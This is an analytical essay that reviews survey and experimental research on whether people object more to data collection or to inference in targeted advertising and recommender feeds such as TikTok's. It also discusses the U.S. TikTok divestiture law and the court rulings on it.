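People object to a company obtaining their records, even when this makes no difference to the advertisements they see. Individual targeting on the device and behavioural targeting both build a profile of the person from the same browsing and use it to choose advertisements. They differ only in whether the records leave the device, and that difference added 0.66 points to the rating, or up to 0.86 in the repeat studies.

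But the two systems that keep browsing records on the device scored 1.7 to 1.8 points higher than contextual targeting, the largest jump in the table. Something about a system that tracks people across the web and sorts them by interest bothers them even when the company doesn't get the records. Some respondents may not have believed that the data would stay on the device. In a follow-up with 501 people, a fuller description of the protections lowered the rating for group targeting from 4.16 to 3.59, still well above the 2.72 for contextual targeting in the first study.

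The large jump can't be attributed to inference alone, because software on the device starts both to record visits to other websites and to draw conclusions from them. Jerath and colleagues ran a regression on the three American studies that seems to separate the two. It attributes up to 1.92 points to targeting and up to 1.39 to tracking, which would suggest that people mind use somewhat more than collection. But the result depends on how they classified the practices. They put tracking on the device at the same "low" level as contextual targeting, which tracks nobody across websites, so the regression had to attribute the whole jump to targeting. If they had classified on-device tracking as a higher level of tracking than contextual targeting, the regression would have attributed part of the jump to tracking.

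Another group of respondents read about a system that tracked people but showed them no advertisements, which is close to the app imagined in the first section that logs every second of viewing and does nothing with it. This condition would have helped separate objections to collection from objections to use, but Jerath and colleagues left it out of the main analysis because they decided it lay outside their theory.

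Targeting individuals rather than groups made little difference. In the first study, moving from group to individual targeting added 0.10 points, which could be chance. Across all four studies it added 0.21 points, which is statistically significant but less than the 0.30 points added by putting untargeted advertisements on a page that had none. Untargeted advertisements use no data about anyone, so some of what people call a privacy violation must be irritation with advertising. The small difference between group and individual targeting fits poorly with the idea that people fear accurate inference, since a profile of one person should reveal more than her membership of a group. However, a label such as "new parents" is already an inference about everyone in the group, and it might already feel personal to them.

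In two of the studies, respondents explained their ratings in writing. Jerath and colleagues had an AI model score 3,457 explanations for five themes. A sense of surveillance was the theme most closely tied to the rating, with more than twice the weight of any other, including expected harm. This doesn't establish that people mind being watched for its own sake, because the scoring rules define surveillance as the sense of being "watched, monitored, tracked, or profiled", and profiling is inference. A respondent who hated being watched would have got the same score as one who hated having things inferred about them.

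None of the six practices matches TikTok's feed. TikTok records what people do in the app and uses it to choose their videos, which goes further than contextual targeting but doesn't require following people to other websites. The study suggests people would find the feed more intrusive than contextual targeting. How much more would depend on whether they mind being recorded by the app they are using as much as being followed elsewhere.

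### Paying to remove the advertisements

An ad-free subscription removes one use of people's data but may not reduce how much is collected. Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026), in *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, surveyed 255 people in the European Union about this in May 2025. About a third worked in legal jobs and another third in technology, but the groups gave similar answers.

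Most respondents (69%) said a platform should collect less data about people who pay for an ad-free plan, but only 17% thought it would. Among those who said it should, the most common reason was that the platform no longer needed the data for targeted advertising. Respondents who gave that reason could evidently accept collection when it funded a free service, but objected when it no longer served that purpose.

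Fewer people, 34%, said it would affect their own decision to subscribe if the platform kept collecting as much data as before, while about half said it wouldn't. Of that half, 39 people said data collection was inevitable, 37 mainly wanted to get rid of the advertisements, and 35 said they weren't concerned. So only about one respondent in seven gave indifference as the reason, and slightly more gave a reason closer to the resignation described in the last section. The question was hypothetical, and nobody had to pay for a subscription.

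Mousavi and colleagues also checked what platforms do when users pay to avoid advertisements. Two of them paid for a month without advertisements on their own Instagram, Facebook and X accounts, and requested copies of their data before, during and after. Of the files that related only to advertising, Instagram dropped four of seven, Facebook dropped five of twelve, and X dropped none of six. X also went on recording installs and logins from two other mobile apps during the ad-free month. Instagram and Facebook stopped adding to their lists of categories inferred about a user for advertisers to target, but they kept the existing categories, so a subscriber who paid to avoid being profiled would still have had a profile on file. The test covered only two people's accounts, and the researchers had no way to check that the platforms handed over everything, so this is a minimum estimate of what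 they keep.

### Selling to someone who will sell it on

Wu (2025), in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, varied what the recipient could do with the data while keeping the data the same. The 1,188 participants, mostly students, answered 50 questions about their habits and attitudes and saw their scores for five personality traits, such as extraversion, next to their names. For each of five prices from $0.01 to $2.99, they then said whether they would release the scores to another, anonymous participant. The experimenter drew the final price at random, so participants couldn't raise it by holding out, even after learning that their data was valuable.

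With one recipient and no mention of resale, 21% of people refused every price. With 30 recipients, 29% refused. When people read that the single recipient could make money by selling the scores to a third party, about 40% refused, roughly as many as when 30 recipients could each resell them. Even when people read only that the recipient could profit, with no mention of a third party, 37% refused.

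People were therefore more put off by one person profiting than by 30 people looking. A wish for secrecy does not easily explain this. Wu suggests that people may think it unfair for others to profit from their data, or feel that they still own it after they have sold it. The scores add up people's own answers, so they are at most a mild kind of inference, and they were the same in every condition. The conditions differed in the terms on which the data passed, which is one of the five features that can make a flow of information unacceptable under the theory of contextual integrity.

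The effect of resale was probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. Each person considered four offers in turn, which encouraged comparison, and over all four the odds of refusing were 2.8 times as high with resale as without. In the first decision, when people had no other offer to compare, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high, and there was no detectable difference in refusals between offers with one recipient who might resell and offers with 30 who wouldn't. Social media users rarely see two sets of privacy terms side by side, so the first decision may better predict how they behave outside the laboratory.

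### Why the prices are unstable

The same person gives very different prices for the same privacy, so comparing how much people would pay to stop collection with how much they would pay to stop inference does not reliably show which they mind more.

In *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein found that women were more likely to choose anonymity if they already had it. They offered 349 women at a Pittsburgh shopping mall a gift card for completing a short survey. The card was worth $10 if it kept no record linking a woman's name to her purchases, and $12 if it did. Some women started with the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, and 52.1% kept the anonymous card. Others started with the $12 card, and only 9.7% swapped it for the anonymous one.

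Since the cards were assigned at random, the two groups should have valued privacy about equally. Yet the first result suggests that half of the women thought it worth more than $2, and the second suggests that a tenth did. The usual explanation is that people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so a woman with the anonymous card thinks about losing her privacy, while a woman with the other card thinks about losing $2. Acquisti and colleagues found a larger gap for privacy than comparable studies had found for ordinary goods. Inattention doesn't explain the gap, because 95.7% of women chose the anonymous card when it was also the one worth $12.

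Even the order of the options may have mattered. Women who started with neither card chose the anonymous card 42.2% of the time when the description listed it first and 26.7% when it came second, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Lin found a much bigger gap by changing whether the boxes started ticked. The typical price for giving up an answer was $69 to $88 higher than for taking it back. These figures are very rough, because almost nobody in the group with ticked boxes changed anything, and the effect of money on them was barely detectable in the model. *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data* (Collis, Moehring and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people wanted for their social media data before and after they received information about it. According to Wu, telling people the market value of their data led them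 to revise their prices.

People don't seem to have a fixed price for their privacy, which is unsurprising since few have ever sold it. Their ranking of what they mind is more stable. Lin's participants were most protective of how many children they had, whether or not the company paid, and Jerath and colleagues found the same ranking of practices four times. Experiments like these can therefore support a claim that people mind one practice more than another, but not that privacy is worth a specific amount such as $2 or $10.

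A TikTok user starts out like the woman with the $12 card. The app is already recording what the user watches, and she would have to give something up to stop it. If she stays, that doesn't tell us what she would have wanted in return for letting the recording begin.

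## How do people react when shown what has been inferred about them?

Most of the experiments in the last section asked people about facts they had typed in themselves or advertising systems they had only read about. None of the participants saw what a real company had inferred about them. The obvious way to test whether people who seem careless with their data would object to such inferences is to show them what has been inferred.

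### Did people already know?

In a Pew Research Center survey in September 2018, 963 American Facebook users opened their own "Your ad preferences" page, which listed the categories Facebook had assigned to them for advertisers to target. Facebook based these on what they posted, liked and shared, and sometimes on what they did on other websites. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) reports that 74% had not known the list existed. Facebook had assigned at least one category to 88% of the users, and 21 or more to a third. After reading their lists, 51% said they were uncomfortable with Facebook making one, and 36% said they were comfortable.

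This fits the claim fairly well, since most people didn't know about the list and about half objected. But they were less naive than the 74% suggests. In another Pew survey a few months earlier, most social media users thought a platform could easily work out their race or ethnicity (84%), hobbies (79%), politics (71%) or religion (65%). Many people evidently assumed that Facebook could draw such conclusions but didn't know that it kept a list they could read.

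People are much worse at predicting which particular facts reveal something about them. *Beyond PII* (2025) examines what a language model can infer from ordinary writing. A mention of a favourite restaurant or some workplace jargon may be enough for a model to guess someone's location or job. People who tried to predict what a model could infer did only slightly better than chance. Studies that show people what has been inferred about them therefore tell them something they could not have worked out alone.

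### Inferences from a phone

In the largest recent study of this kind, Radway and colleagues paid 465 Americans $15 each to install PRIVA-SEE, an app the researchers had built to imitate what an advertising company could do with AI. The app collected each person's calendar, contacts, current location and ten photographs, giving priority to photographs likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with "private" or "secret" in the name. Two openly available language models then inferred things about the person's health, politics, relationships and habits, and a further step selected the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants rated these five one at a time.

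Participants called 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate, even though the app had seen only a small part of what was on their phones. It worked out that one person took medication for attention deficit disorder and that another had applied for food benefits. It also inferred from an ultrasound appointment in a calendar that a participant's sister-in-law, who was not in the study, was pregnant.

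The accuracy figures slightly overstate how well the app made inferences. About a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", and such statements are much more likely to be true than statements about one person. Some of the others were hardly inferences. For example, the app told one person a car insurance policy number that it had read from a photograph of the insurance card.

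Before installing the app, and again after deleting it, participants said how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to four kinds of data. Radway and colleagues report the change in log-odds. The odds are the chance that a person is comfortable divided by the chance that she isn't, and a change of −1.13 in log-odds multiplies them by about 0.32. For access to photographs, the odds for a typical participant fell from about 1.06 to 0.34, which means that her chance of being at least somewhat comfortable fell from 52% to 26%. The same calculation for all four kinds of data gives these figures:

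| Kind of data | Change in log-odds | Chance of being comfortable before | Chance of being comfortable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera roll | −1.13 | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | −0.82 | 41% | 24% |
| Location | −0.73 | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | −0.52 | 19% | 12% |

These are large changes for an experience that took about half an hour. The figure for contacts is the least certain, because its published margin of error is about fifty times narrower than the others, which probably means the software miscalculated it.

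Seeing what had been inferred about them reduced people's comfort with sharing data most when they disliked the inferences. The log-odds of being comfortable sharing photographs fell by 1.77 for someone whose comfort with the five inferences was one standard deviation below average, and by 0.49 for someone one standard deviation above. Radway and colleagues also say that willingness to share fell most among people who thought their inferences were accurate. Their figures give little support for this, because the margins of error on the effect of accuracy include zero for photographs, calendars and locations.

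It is harder to tell whether participants were reacting to the inferences or to the data. Of the participants, 52% said they would handle permissions differently in future. The largest group, 21.5% of all participants, said they now understood better what data a permission covers. Another 14% said they understood better what software could infer from that data, and 16.3% said only that they would share less. PRIVA-SEE may have reminded someone of an insurance card she had forgotten was in her camera roll, and that is a reason to worry about collection. To separate the two reactions, Radway and colleagues would have needed to show a second group the ten photographs and calendar entries that the app had taken, without the inferences.

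The results are evidence against the view that people care little about either their data or what can be inferred from it. Of the 28% who said they would not change, about a quarter were already careful about permissions. Only about 5% of all participants said they generally didn't mind about their privacy, and 1% said they had nothing to hide or fear. But everyone had just spent half an hour on a study about privacy, and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers.

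### Are accurate inferences worse?

In these studies, inaccurate inferences bothered people more than accurate ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people objected to how much software can work out about them. Radway and colleagues found that people were comfortable with 66% of the inferences they rated accurate and only 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. Among the Facebook users, 78% of those who thought their list was wrong were uncomfortable with it, compared with 48% of those who thought it was right.

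Monteiro and colleagues found the same with 18 regular users of ChatGPT, who each uploaded their conversation history to a tool called the Reflective Layer. The tool picked out facts from their messages, then drew conclusions about their interests, relationships, goals, habits, identity and psychological traits. Participants browsed these for about 15 minutes and chose one from each category to rate. The tool then added the most sensitive of the rest in each category. The 215 ratings averaged 3.97 out of 5 for comfort.

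Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of those, or 9%. They rated about 34 inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of those, or roughly two thirds. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another had asked for something once, and the tool inferred a habit.

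Some people also worry about what might happen to them if others believe a wrong inference. In the PRIVA-SEE study, one participant whose income the app had overestimated didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to believe the estimate. Others enjoyed the app's mistakes, and one was happy for it to overestimate his prestige.

People would not necessarily welcome a company that knew everything about them. Correct inferences are often about dull facts, such as a person's line of work, which may already be on LinkedIn. When people in the PRIVA-SEE study disliked an accurate inference, they described the subject as sensitive or private in 65% of cases. One participant objected to an inference linking her to addiction recovery because it could expose people she knew. Monteiro and colleagues' participants disliked accurate inferences about painful periods in their lives, gender identity and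 unpublished research. A 2024 study by Asthana and colleagues of the inferences AI makes to personalise services found that people were least comfortable with data on protected attributes such as race, according to *Impressively Scary* (West, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2025).

Accurate inferences may cause most of the discomfort, because they are more common. In the Pew survey, 59% of users considered their list accurate, and 48% of those were uncomfortable with it, which is 28% of all users. Only 21% of all users were uncomfortable with a list they considered inaccurate.

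Not every study has found that people prefer accurate inferences. Radway and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Reitinger and others used a browser extension to show people the interests Google had recorded for advertising. Participants tended to find accurate inferences "creepy" and were relieved by wrong ones. *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* reports that people are sometimes more comfortable and sometimes less when an advertisement is relevant to them. This is easy to believe, since a new mother might like an advertisement for prams and hate one for antidepressants, even if both were relevant to her.

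### Surprise

Monteiro and colleagues also asked whether each inference was intrusive and whether it was surprising. The average comfort rating was 1.74 for the 23 inferences that were both, 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.82 for the 82 that were clearly neither. The low ratings for intrusive inferences are not very informative, because calling an inference intrusive is nearly the same as saying it makes you uncomfortable. The effect of surprise is more informative. Among intrusive inferences, the surprising ones scored about 1.4 points lower, although a group of 12 is too small for a precise estimate.

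Fifteen of the 18 participants wondered how the system could have known. When the tool suggested that one woman might be socially isolated, she didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected software to be able to tell from her conversations. Another was upset by an inference about how she had coped with caring for someone while studying, but her complaint was about how much she had told OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

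West and colleagues showed 21 people the output of the image-recognition software inside the TikTok and Instagram apps while it ran. TikTok's software surprised many of them. It estimated a person's age and gender from every frame the camera took, starting when the user opened the camera in the app, even if she applied no filter and recorded nothing. Instagram's software ran only when a user selected a photograph for a short video, and scored the picture for more than 500 concepts, such as whether it showed a beach. The researchers did not know what either company did with the results, and told participants so.

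Ten people preferred TikTok's software, which inferred far less, and seven preferred Instagram's. Several found Instagram's long list of concepts confusing, whereas age and gender seemed obvious things for an advertiser to want. But TikTok was the one they called creepy, because it analysed them without telling them and before they had decided to share anything, and one man realised that he had used the app in the shower.

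The man objected to the collection of the pictures as much as to the inference. He would presumably have been just as embarrassed if the app had stored them without estimating his age. But one mother, whose child is non-binary, was angry specifically about the inference, because she thought software should not assign anyone a gender.

People's discomfort might fade once they are no longer surprised. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became less concerned after using a dashboard that showed them their data. In their own study, participants were mostly curious. On five-point scales, they rated themselves on average 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset", and one said the tool was almost like a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

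### Who uses the inference

Monteiro and colleagues then asked how comfortable participants would be if particular companies used each inference for particular purposes. The average ratings out of 5 depended heavily on the answer:

| Who would use it, and for what | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
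| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

People were slightly happier for the platform to use an inference about their relationships than for advertisers to use one about their interests. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the platform an average rating of 3.56. The inferences were identical in each row, so this strongly supports the view that people care about who receives information and why.

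The ratings can't show whether the recipient or the purpose matters more, because the survey paired each recipient with only one purpose. For instance, nobody rated OpenAI using an inference to sell advertisements. Participants also had trouble with the last row, and about half found the idea of a tool acting for them too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

Their explanations resemble contextual integrity. They had chosen to use the AI platform and got something in return, but they had made no such bargain with advertisers. They also objected when the platform used information from one part of their lives in another. One man who had brainstormed about acting for a business course didn't want ChatGPT to treat acting as one of his interests. Some feared that advertisers would exploit a person's weaknesses, such as a health problem.

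West and colleagues found less agreement about whether keeping inferences on the phone helps. Of the 11 people who discussed this, five said it would change how they felt and six said it wouldn't. Some of the six didn't believe a company that earns its money from data would leave any of it on the phone.

TikTok chooses both the videos and the advertisements its users see, and it can use the same viewing records for both. A mother might like a feed full of videos about newborn sleep but dislike getting advertisements for nappies because she watched those videos. Researchers who asked her only whether she was comfortable with the feed would miss this.

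### What users think of a feed that knows them

TikTok users see what the recommender system has inferred about them every time they open the app, but only as a series of videos, so they have to guess what the inferences are. Masood and colleagues review research on the theories users develop about this. People try to "train" the feed, then interpret the next videos as a response to what they did. This is partly an illusion, since a like doesn't immediately bring more of the same. So users may think the software has understood them when it is only showing videos it would have shown anyway.

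Some users like to see themselves in the feed. In one study in that review, Angela Lee and colleagues interviewed 24 TikTok users about the feed and their sense of self. The interviewees saw the For You feed as reflecting who they were, including sides of them that changed over time. Other users try to influence what the feed reflects. Li and colleagues describe earlier research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos to make their feeds fit their identities, and to push back against what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups.

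Others resent it. One participant in West and colleagues' study had deleted TikTok before the study because it felt "way too personal", and thought that seeing the software confirmed the decision was right.

Li and colleagues' interviews give the best picture of what users want from a feed, but they are weak evidence about TikTok. Of the 34 people they interviewed in 2022 and 2023, 29 used TikTok's sister app Douyin and only one used TikTok. Many disliked the thought that the apps were monitoring them, and some believed that the apps listened to their conversations. One of them therefore talked loudly about subjects he wanted to see videos about.

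But they rarely tried to change their feeds to protect their privacy. Twenty-three wanted more relevant recommendations, 18 wanted more variety, 11 wanted to remove offensive videos or advertisements, and two wanted privacy. Like the ChatGPT users, they were bothered by inferences that didn't fit them, usually because the inferences were mistaken or out of date. One woman who had moved on to a new animated series kept being shown videos and merchandise from the old one. Another looked up exam centres and was shown good-luck rituals, which she didn't believe in and which made her anxious.

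Masood and colleagues have experimental evidence that people value TikTok's selection of videos. They had 68 people browse their own For You feeds in two ten-minute sessions. In one session, software secretly removed a small, random sample of the recommended videos. People's experience of the feed got worse, even though TikTok had chosen every video they saw. They seem to like the particular sequence that the recommender system produces, but this doesn't mean they approve of how TikTok produces it.

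Li and colleagues recruited people who had used such apps for at least six months, so the sample also leaves out anyone who had quit because they felt the app had inferred too much about them. Of the 34 participants, 25 were aged 18 to 25.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies give quite different impressions. Half the Facebook users objected to their lists, but the ChatGPT users were mostly interested in theirs. The main differences between the studies are these:

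| Study | Participants | Who made the inferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitlin and colleagues | 963 Facebook users, representative of the US | Facebook, for advertisers | 51% uncomfortable, 36% comfortable |
| Radway and colleagues | 465 people from a paid online panel | A university's software, which deleted them afterwards | Average comfort of 3.46 out of 5 |
| Monteiro and colleagues | 18 frequent ChatGPT users | A research tool, which kept them private unless the participant shared them | Average comfort of 3.97 out of 5 |
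| West and colleagues | 21 people recruited through a university | TikTok and Instagram, on the phone | 8 of 17 later reported changing their behaviour |

The 3.46 is the average total for five inferences, 17.3 out of 25, divided by five. People who installed PRIVA-SEE were only about half a point less comfortable than the ChatGPT users, and both groups were above the middle of the scale. Willingness to share dropped among people who were, on average, fairly comfortable with the inferences themselves. They may have been thinking about what a social media company would do with the same data, which the question about sharing mentioned.

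Who held the inferences probably explains much of the difference. The Facebook users were judging a list that a company had made for advertisers, while the ChatGPT users were judging conclusions that a research tool had drawn for them to look at. When Monteiro and colleagues asked the ChatGPT users to imagine advertisers using the same conclusions, average comfort fell to 2.58, below the middle of the scale and close to how the Facebook users felt. It also helped that the Reflective Layer showed people which messages had led to each inference, which made the process less mysterious than Facebook's.

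The date may also matter. Pew ran its survey about six months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when Facebook's reputation was especially bad.

Both newer studies probably understate how much the general public would mind, because their participants were volunteers. About half of the eligible people offered a place in the PRIVA-SEE study didn't take it up, and those most worried about their privacy had the best reason to refuse. Radway and colleagues point out that their participants scored about as high on a standard privacy-concern questionnaire as people in earlier research, but a person can be very concerned and still give her photographs to a university she trusts. The ChatGPT users had to upload their conversations, and 15 of the 18 used such tools every day, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than most people.

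On the other hand, these studies favored sensitive inferences. Radway and colleagues had their software look for the most sensitive inferences it could find, and Monteiro and colleagues added the most sensitive ones that participants had passed over. A typical list of advertising categories contains more about food and hobbies. A company that showed everyone their whole profile might therefore get a calmer reaction than these researchers did, at least from people whose profiles were mostly accurate.

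Few of the studies followed people long enough to see whether they acted on what they learned. Radway and colleagues asked what people would be willing to share but didn't check participants' phones later. Hitlin and colleagues mention that Facebook users could opt out of the categories but don't say how many did.

West and colleagues followed up two weeks after their last interview. Of the 17 people who replied, eight said they had changed their behaviour, including four who had told the interviewer they wouldn't. One had stopped TikTok from using her camera and microphone and warned her grown-up children. Another had reduced the apps' permissions, and others were using Instagram less. This suggests that people can underestimate their own reaction, whereas the usual complaint is that they say they care and then do nothing. But the changes were self-reported, and without a comparison group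 we can't tell how many people would have cut down on Instagram that summer anyway. If the four who didn't reply had changed nothing, the share who changed their behaviour would fall from 47% to 38%.

The clearest changes, to cameras and permissions, limited what the apps could collect. Phone settings allow little else, because a user can block the camera but can't tell TikTok to stop inferring that she has a baby. Apps that let users turn off personalisation make that option unattractive. Three of Li and colleagues' participants had turned it off on Xiaohongshu, for privacy or because they feared becoming addicted. Their feeds became much less interesting, and all three turned it back on.

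## Did Congress and the courts act against the data or the algorithm?

Under the divestiture law, TikTok could keep recording what its users watched and drawing conclusions about them, such as that the new mother had a baby, as long as no company under Chinese control took part. The government defended the law with one argument about Americans' data and another about the algorithm, and the Supreme Court upheld it on the data argument alone.

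### What the law forbids

The law, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, forbids app stores to distribute or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the US and forbids hosting companies to provide its servers. It doesn't prohibit people from using TikTok. A company that violates the law can owe up to $5,000 for each user who gets access as a result, or up to $850 billion for all 170 million American users.

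The law names ByteDance, TikTok and their subsidiaries, so it covers them without anyone having to prove anything about them. For it to cover any other app, the president must first decide that the app is a significant threat to national security and report to Congress. The company must also be controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which includes any company at least 20% owned by people or firms from those countries.

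This second route covers only apps that have more than a million monthly users and let them post things for other users to see. A Chinese weather app that logged the exact location of ten million Americans would not qualify, because its users don't post anything. Apps mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel are also exempt. RedNote, which many people use for shopping advice, might try to claim that exemption.

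An app can stay in the US, or return, after a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that the sale ends the foreign adversary's control and rules out any operational relationship with the former owner, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data. So Congress named both the algorithm and the data. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* summarises President Trump's later order, which presented the joint venture as a sale of this kind.

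ByteDance had 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to sell TikTok. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump instead told the attorney general on 20 January not to enforce the law for 75 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), his order did not cite the extension or describe any progress towards a sale.

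A new owner could collect the same data and run the same kind of algorithm. In the terms of contextual integrity, Congress changed who could receive the information but not the type of information.

### The government's two reasons

The first reason for the law was that China could use ByteDance to obtain Americans' data. Chinese law requires companies to help the state with intelligence work and to give it access to the data they hold. The second reason was that China could make ByteDance secretly change what Americans see on TikTok. *The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, includes both reasons, describing the bill as a way to stop China "targeting, surveilling, and manipulating" Americans.

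These are separate risks. Someone in Beijing could copy the new mother's viewing log without changing her feed. Someone could also make the feed show her less about Taiwan, which the government singled out as a possible flashpoint, without any of her data leaving the US.

The second reason was harder to defend because the First Amendment protects speech, and the Supreme Court had decided in 2024 that a platform engages in speech when it chooses which posts to show. American judges test laws that burden speech with varying strictness, called levels of scrutiny. A city's ban on loudspeakers after ten at night, for example, applies whatever the speaker says, so it is "content neutral" and judges use intermediate scrutiny. The city must show that the ban serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

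If the city banned only loudspeakers that criticised the mayor, the ban would be "content based", and judges would use strict scrutiny. The city would then need a compelling interest, and it would lose if a less restrictive rule could serve that interest almost as well. The level of scrutiny mattered for TikTok because the company had offered the government a less restrictive plan. Under strict scrutiny, that plan would have defeated the law if it worked almost as well as a sale, whereas the law could survive intermediate scrutiny even if the plan was adequate.

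TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the law. Judges ruled on it in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), from the federal appeals court that Congress had chosen to hear such challenges, and then in the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). All twelve judges would have let the law stand, but they did not agree on why:

| Opinion | Level of scrutiny | China obtaining data | China shaping the feed |
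|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, two judges | Strict, without deciding that it was required | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| D.C. Circuit, Chief Judge Srinivasan | Intermediate | Important interest | Important interest |
| Supreme Court | Intermediate | Sufficient alone | Not decided |
| Justice Gorsuch, separately | Doubted that the law was content neutral | Compelling | Glad the Court did not endorse it |

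Justice Sotomayor also wrote separately, but only about whether the First Amendment applied at all.

### Both reasons succeed in the D.C. Circuit

In the case that the D.C. Circuit decided on 6 December 2024, TikTok argued that the government had its facts about data collection wrong. It said that the current app could only estimate a user's location, and that it read a phone's contact list only with permission. The judges thought these details hardly mattered, because the government did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises and doubted that it could check whether ByteDance kept them. They also noted that TikTok's privacy policy lets the company use what it collects to "infer additional information" about its users.

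On manipulation, the two judges in the majority held that the law targeted secret control by a foreign government, not any message. After a sale, they wrote, the new owners could show the same mix of videos, and Americans could still watch as much Chinese propaganda as they liked. They also argued that the law served the values behind the First Amendment, because an American government could not lawfully control a platform as China might.

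TikTok replied that China would never allow the algorithm to be exported, so a sale would leave Americans with a different app. The judges answered that China would be to blame for that, and that Congress did not have to write its laws to suit China's preferences.

Srinivasan reached the same result under intermediate scrutiny. He argued that the worry about manipulation was not a dislike of pro-Chinese opinions. For example, China might want to promote anti-Chinese videos by Americans to create an excuse for something it already planned to do, and Congress would object to that too. He also pointed out that the US had restricted foreign control of radio since 1912, and that the court had recently let regulators bar Chinese-controlled firms from American telephone networks.

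At the September hearing, he had put the government's position to TikTok's lawyer in similar terms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said TikTok's American company could choose videos "to its heart's content" as long as China did not control it.

### The Supreme Court relies on data alone

The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the deadline. In an unsigned opinion, the justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They held that stopping China from collecting data on 170 million people had nothing to do with what those people were saying, so the law had to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which it did.

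TikTok argued that the worry about manipulation tainted the whole law, because Congress would not have passed it over data alone. The justices accepted that test but found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. They relied on a House report that dealt overwhelmingly with data, and noted that no legislator seemed to have disputed the data risk.

The House vote gives the Court's finding some support. In March 2024 the House passed its version of the bill by 352 to 65, so the bill would still have had a simple majority if 143 supporters had switched sides. The Senate's 79 to 18 vote, which the justices also cited, is poor evidence because senators were voting on a large spending package that included the law.

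Other evidence suggests that Congress also cared about manipulation. If its only worry had been data, it would have had little reason to leave out the Chinese weather app and cover only apps on which people share content. The justices replied that Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time. That answers the legal objection, but it doesn't explain why Congress chose this part. Srinivasan pointed out that, in the D.C. Circuit, the government had not argued that data alone could justify the law.

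The ban on cooperating over the algorithm was the hardest part of the law to justify by concerns about data. The users who sued argued that such concerns could not justify it. The justices answered that ByteDance used Americans' data to train the algorithm in China and that, according to the government, the company had refused to stop. They added that data sharing between ByteDance and TikTok would be difficult to monitor. On this view, the algorithm is another way for data to reach China.

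That answer is reasonable for a feed that learns continuously from its viewers. But ByteDance could also send finished software to the US and let Americans train it on American servers, with no data going back. The law forbids this too, because it counts as cooperation on an algorithm. The difficulty of monitoring explains part of that ban, but the ban makes more sense as a precaution against manipulation, a justification the Court declined to rule on.

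Gorsuch was glad the Court did not address that reason. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, since editors make unexplained choices about stories every day, and Americans are free to make such choices together with a foreign adversary. But he thought the government had a compelling interest in preventing spying. He was especially troubled that TikTok could read the contact lists of users who allowed it and collect the names and photographs of people who had never consented.

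Sotomayor thought the First Amendment plainly applied, partly because the law would limit whom TikTok could work with on its algorithm even after a sale, and she saw no reason to leave the question open. She agreed with the rest of the opinion, including its reliance on concerns about data collection.

### What the judges meant by data

The Supreme Court did not distinguish between what TikTok collects and what it infers. The opinion lists data that TikTok collects, such as ages, phone numbers, contacts, private messages and videos watched. It then describes the government's fears that China could track the locations of federal employees, build dossiers for blackmail, and spy on companies.

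Some of these uses need little more than the records. A phone's location shows where an official is, and ByteDance employees hoped that IP addresses would show which of their colleagues had met reporters. Private messages may contain a secret outright. But a list of watched videos is useful for blackmail mainly because someone can infer from it that an official is, for example, gay, ill or in debt.

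A spy agency could use such conclusions even if most of them were wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 officials with security clearances use TikTok and 1% of them have a gambling problem. If software that studies their viewing flags 70% of the gamblers and 5% of everyone else, it would flag 700 officials correctly and 4,950 wrongly. Only about one in eight of those flagged would be gamblers, but the agency would have cut its list of people to investigate from 100,000 to 5,650. A foreign state might therefore tolerate more errors than a lender or an employer could.

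The government also feared that China would use the data to improve its artificial intelligence, which requires no information about any particular official. An FBI official told the D.C. Circuit that a huge set of data on Americans could improve it greatly. This is the data externality on a national scale, because software trained on data from TikTok's users could also work on Americans who had never opened the app.

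The government also worried about teenagers who might work for it one day. What a 15-year-old watches in 2024 is of no interest to a spy, but it might be in 2040 if she has joined the State Department and someone kept the log. Brookman and Hans give this risk of later use as a reason to limit collection.

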